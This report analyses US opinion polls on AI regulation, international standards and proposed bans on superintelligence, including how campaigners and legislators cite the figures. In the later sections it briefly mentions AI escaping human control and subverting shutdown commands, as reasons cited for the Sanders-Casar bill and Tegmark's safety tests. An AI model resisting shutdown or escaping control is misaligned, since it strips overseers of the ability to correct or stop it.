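Concern about rivals can also make people want more restrictions. In AIPI's June survey, 71% prioritised keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritised developers' freedom to innovate. Export controls had 64% support. Respondents who want to hold back adversaries could still favour either caution or speed at home.

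### Shared standards and coordination

An international agreement could remove the fear of falling behind, because rivals would accept the same limits. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. Respondents read the argument in favor, that AI risks cross borders and coordination would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read the argument against, that agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies and slow progress while China continued without restrictions. After reading both, 55% supported shared standards, 26% opposed them and 19% were unsure.

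Of the eight proposals AIPI tested in this format, shared standards had the lowest support and the highest opposition. Mandatory safety tests before release, a domestic policy, had 71% support and 13% opposition. The arguments about China and foreign influence may each explain part of the difference, but AIPI didn't test them separately. Republicans supported shared standards by 49% to 33%. That result is missing from a chart in AIPI's report with the heading "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%".

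A month earlier, Fox News found much less enthusiasm for international coordination. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of 1,002 registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence, and independents split evenly.

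The alternatives offered in the two polls help explain their different results. AIPI asked whether people supported or opposed a specific form of cooperation, while Fox let people who disliked coordination choose independent action, which many voters find attractive in its own right. Fox also asked about regulation in general, without mentioning safety standards. Among AIPI respondents with an opinion, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, so uncertainty doesn't explain the gap.

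Support for cooperation also depends on who the partners are. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to advance AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% wanted it to work alone. But Gallup asked about developing AI, and people may want allies' help building a technology without wanting a treaty to limit it. Fox's "other countries" could also include China.

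### Treaties and international bodies

Support for an international ban was strongest in a University of Maryland poll on lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. In July and August 2025, the university asked 1,202 adults about a treaty that would ban the development of these weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

After a briefing, 60–64% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain an advantage if America and its allies held back. The arguments in favour convinced 74–81%. In the end 74% supported the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support had been 81% in 2024.

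This poll is useful evidence that Americans can accept a binding AI treaty after hearing the case against it, but weaker evidence that they would accept one on superintelligence. A machine that kills people without human control is easy to picture and has few peaceful uses. Supporters of superintelligence promise cures for diseases and great wealth, which voters might be much less willing to give up.

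*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

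This is somewhat weaker evidence of openness to international oversight than the paper suggests. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, and the question was about running AI systems rather than inspecting or prohibiting them. The paper also treats "none of the above" as having no opinion, although some of those respondents may have distrusted every institution on the list.

The paper's statistical model, which estimates how people's attitudes relate to their choice of an institution over "none of the above", is more informative about China. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but had no statistically significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership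 by about 23%. So worry about China seems to increase trust in American institutions without clearly reducing trust in multinational ones.

In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), international scientific organisations were among the top three choices to decide how both expert-level and superhuman AI should be developed, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. People who trust scientists from many countries with these decisions may not trust a treaty negotiated by those countries' governments.

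None of these polls asked about a treaty banning superintelligence. The treaty in Maryland's poll banned a kind of weapon, and the agreement in AIPI's would set standards for AI that companies could still build. The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 question was about prohibiting superintelligence, but it didn't specify whether the ban would apply only in the US or worldwide.

None of these polls asked whether the United States should hold back if China does not. AIPI, Fox News and the University of Maryland all mentioned foreign rivals as a reason to reject caution or an agreement, but respondents were also weighing other considerations. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a different question in June, about the importance of American leadership and whether the United States or China was ahead. Some supporters of a ban would want it only if China joined, and others would want it regardless.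 A pollster could separate the two groups by telling half the sample that China had agreed to a verified ban and the other half that it had refused.

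## How campaigners, legislators and critics use the results

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. FLI released its survey of 2,000 adults at the same time. In the press release, which it later reposted as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI cited the survey as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" that buy-in.

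### Public consent as a condition

Campaigners usually cite polls as a reason to adopt a policy. The Statement on Superintelligence also makes public consent a condition for lifting the ban it proposes, so the ban would continue without that consent even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. FLI's poll is therefore both an argument for the ban and evidence that one condition for lifting it is unmet.

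The statement doesn't define "strong" buy-in or specify who would measure it and in which countries. An election, a vote in Congress or a poll could each count. If a poll were used, the wording of one question could determine whether building superintelligence was legal.

FLI's own survey suggests that many people would drop their objections if scientists dropped theirs. In the survey, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, 34% would accept it once it was shown to be safe, and 32% held ambiguous or favourable views, so about two-thirds might consent. This assumes they would believe the scientists, but Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, found that one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

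Some developers also seem to have thought they needed public consent. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement. Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), or people would be angry and not let the company build it.

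### Where the "95%" comes from

In the press release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He repeated the figure the following month in a debate that Shapira hosted and transcribed (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible", and no question in the survey produced it directly.

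| Answer on superhuman AI | Share | In the 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Yes |
| Develop it only once shown to be safe and controllable | 34% | Yes |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Yes |
| Normal business processes | about 11% | Yes |
| Remainder | 4% | Yes |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | No |

About a third of the 95% therefore had not asked for superhuman AI to be stopped or held back. Those who chose normal business processes are the hardest to count as opponents of a race, because they were content to let the leading companies carry on as usual, and FLI describes those companies as racing and objects to it.

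The press release also equates the 5% with support for the "current status quo of unregulated development". The answer about normal business processes describes the status quo at least as well, and including the people who chose it would raise the figure to 16%. The survey does support the strong claims that 64% wanted superhuman AI developed only once it is safe, or never, and that very few people wanted it developed as fast as possible.

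Other supporters described the results more carefully. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote that about two in three adults opposed creating superintelligence "at least until it is proven safe and controllable". It used this to answer critics who had dismissed worries about AI for lack of public support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gave the 30% and 34% separately and disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reported "64% agreement" with the statement itself, although the question those respondents answered had no public buy-in condition and almost half of them wanted a permanent ban.

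### The poll on the Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator set safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

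Six days later the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. Its article paraphrases the question and names no sponsor, so readers can't tell from the article how neutral the wording was.

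The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and respondents apparently gave one answer for both, so someone who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban could still say yes. The 68% is therefore evidence of support for the package, but not of a majority for a permanent ban on its own. In FLI's 2025 survey, only 30% chose "never".

The announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of humanity, but it cites no poll. The survey provided a figure to support that appeal two weeks before the bill was introduced on 23 September. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that the bill's backers were by then presenting it as a priority for Congress and for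 possible presidential candidates.

Sanders also cited a Quinnipiac poll in his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. In the poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. These are good reasons for Congress to act on AI, but a voter worried about jobs might prefer retraining or higher taxes on AI companies to a ban on superintelligence.

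### Which red lines are popular

A red line is a capability or use of AI that governments or companies agree never to allow, or not to allow until stated conditions are met. In Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (February 2026), Tegmark urged lawmakers to put "overwhelmingly popular red lines into law", referring to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. He didn't cite a poll, though for weapons he could have cited the University of Maryland's treaty poll. Quoting his phrase in support of a superintelligence ban misuses it, because the statement doesn't mention superintelligence.

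Advocates of international red lines don't always rely on public opinion. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus quotes a call for governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, that call includes no condition about public consent.

### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Most polls on banning superintelligence come from organisations that want limits on AI, and campaign groups choose which polls to repeat. For example, Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) still listed the AI Policy Institute's 2023 finding that 72% of respondents preferred to slow AI down, although the question apparently had no middle option.

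Polls from other organisations support sponsors' claims that the public is cautious. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. These figures are close to FLI's, although Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have raised support.

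In a June and July survey using a probability panel, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of respondents thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it was doing too much. Even among heavy users of AI, 63% said too little. These results counter the charge that polls on AI regulation in general are biased, but not the same charge against polls on a ban, which the survey didn't cover.

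Industry groups could test those figures with their own polls, but they do not appear to have published one on banning superintelligence. The centrist think tank Third Way surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July 2026. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that respondents worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families and wanted guardrails.

### How much respondents need to know

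Few people have studied superintelligence, and a critic can reasonably ask why governments should follow opinions that some respondents formed while reading the question. Supporters of limits can reply that people who scored high on Bryson Gillette's AI knowledge test were more cautious, but people could also score points on that test for knowing about AI's dangers.

The University of Maryland's poll is better evidence of informed opinion, since its respondents read arguments on both sides before supporting a weapons treaty. A similar poll on superintelligence would show whether people still support a ban after reading the arguments against it.

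The Statement on Superintelligence also requires less expertise from the public than the objection implies. Scientists would judge whether the technology was safe, leaving the public to decide whether it wanted it. People can have a sound opinion on how much risk they will accept without understanding how a model works. They are less well placed to choose between a ban and a licensing system, because that choice depends on how each would work in practice.

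### What "superintelligence" and "proven safe" would mean in law

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on AI, made the most detailed objections to the statement. In his debate with Tegmark, he called both superintelligence and a ban on it "nebulous". A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expected any definition to cover systems people would want. He gave the example of an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and become better than any human at law and coding. He thought such a system could exist by about 2030 without threatening anyone.

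His objection to the safety condition has several steps:

- Researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe by theory alone, so they would have to build at least large parts of it.
- A ban would make that illegal for everyone except a group with special permission.
- That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the "until proven safe" condition was there to win over people like Ball. The condition probably does win over survey respondents, but Ball finds it the hardest part to put into practice.

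Tegmark first replied that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate he went further, saying that a law needn't define superintelligence at all. Instead, companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system wouldn't, for instance, escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. He compared this with drug approval and with the rules for nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate before construction that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely.

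Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark did not disagree. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, also described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". If they are right, the statement's closest equivalent in the polls may be mandatory guardrails or government review of new models. Voters preferred guardrails to AIPI's temporary ban by 66% to 21%. The policy Tegmark defended may therefore be more popular than a ban, but he can't use support for a prohibition as a direct measure of support for his policy.

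Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a much broader definition than the polls do. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the "expert-level AI" in FLI's 2025 survey than to its superhuman AI. Only 17% wanted expert-level AI never developed, compared with 30% for superhuman AI.

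Del Schlangen makes a related objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's announcement gives this some support. It says the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and cites recent cases of AI escaping human control to justify the ban. Voters who had some future machine in mind may not have meant to outlaw products they use.

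### Costs and foreign rivals

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Ball added that slowing down would be very harmful if other countries didn't, and doubted that governments could get the cooperation a ban would need.

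Many poll questions do leave these costs out, and naming them might lower support. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from another campaign group, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions also differ in other ways, but a majority still supported oversight when the question named a cost.

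FLI's 2025 survey is less open to this objection than most. Respondents rated the benefits of superhuman AI, including competition with other countries, before giving their final answer. In 2024, TIME reported that most voters in an AIPI poll rejected the argument that America should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China.

People who reject an unregulated race might still oppose a ban that China could ignore. FLI also didn't tell its respondents what enforcement would involve. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and a "corporate death penalty" on companies, and support might fall if a question mentioned either penalty.

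### Few people vote on AI

In 2023 fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the top issue. By 2026 it had become a higher priority for people, but was still a low one compared with other issues. The Argument (2026), a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the increase comes from letting people name two issues instead of one.

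In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Of all voters, 25% thought so but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. By this rough calculation, about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Fear of extinction seems to have had almost no effect on which issues voters prioritized. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explained that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

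Politicians have behaved accordingly. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely presidential candidates who avoided supporting a moratorium but took a hard line on data centres, which voters can see from their homes. Illinois governor JB Pritzker, for example, revoked tax breaks for data centres.

Campaigners can reply that salience changes. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. But people are not especially good at predicting what will matter to them, and some may have been predicting what would matter to others. When salience is low, a legislator can ignore people's stated preferences at little risk, even if those preferences are real.

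### From majority support to an international rule

The case for agreeing limits in advance depends on the harm being irreversible. Ball prefers to let companies build a technology first, then deal with harms through the courts and write standards based on experience. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball accepted that liability wouldn't help then, but he thought extinction unlikely and expected rules written without experience to be burdensome and possibly worse for safety.

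He also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds. A campaigner could call a 64% majority such an impulse. Whether government should act on it before any disaster is a question about democracy and risk that polls can't settle.

| Premise | Can a poll support it? |
|---|---|
| Most Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe | Yes, and several polls do |
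| They would still want this if China refused to join | Yes, but no pollster has asked directly |
| People in other countries agree | Yes, with polls in those countries |
| Superintelligence could cause irreversible harm | No, a poll can only measure how many people believe it |
| Lawyers can define the banned systems without banning useful ones | No |
| Governments can detect and stop violations abroad | No |
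| Governments should follow the majority on this issue | No, this is a moral and political judgement |

The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". American public opinion could help such an agreement get through Congress, but other governments would decide for their own reasons whether to sign, and some are not accountable to voters.
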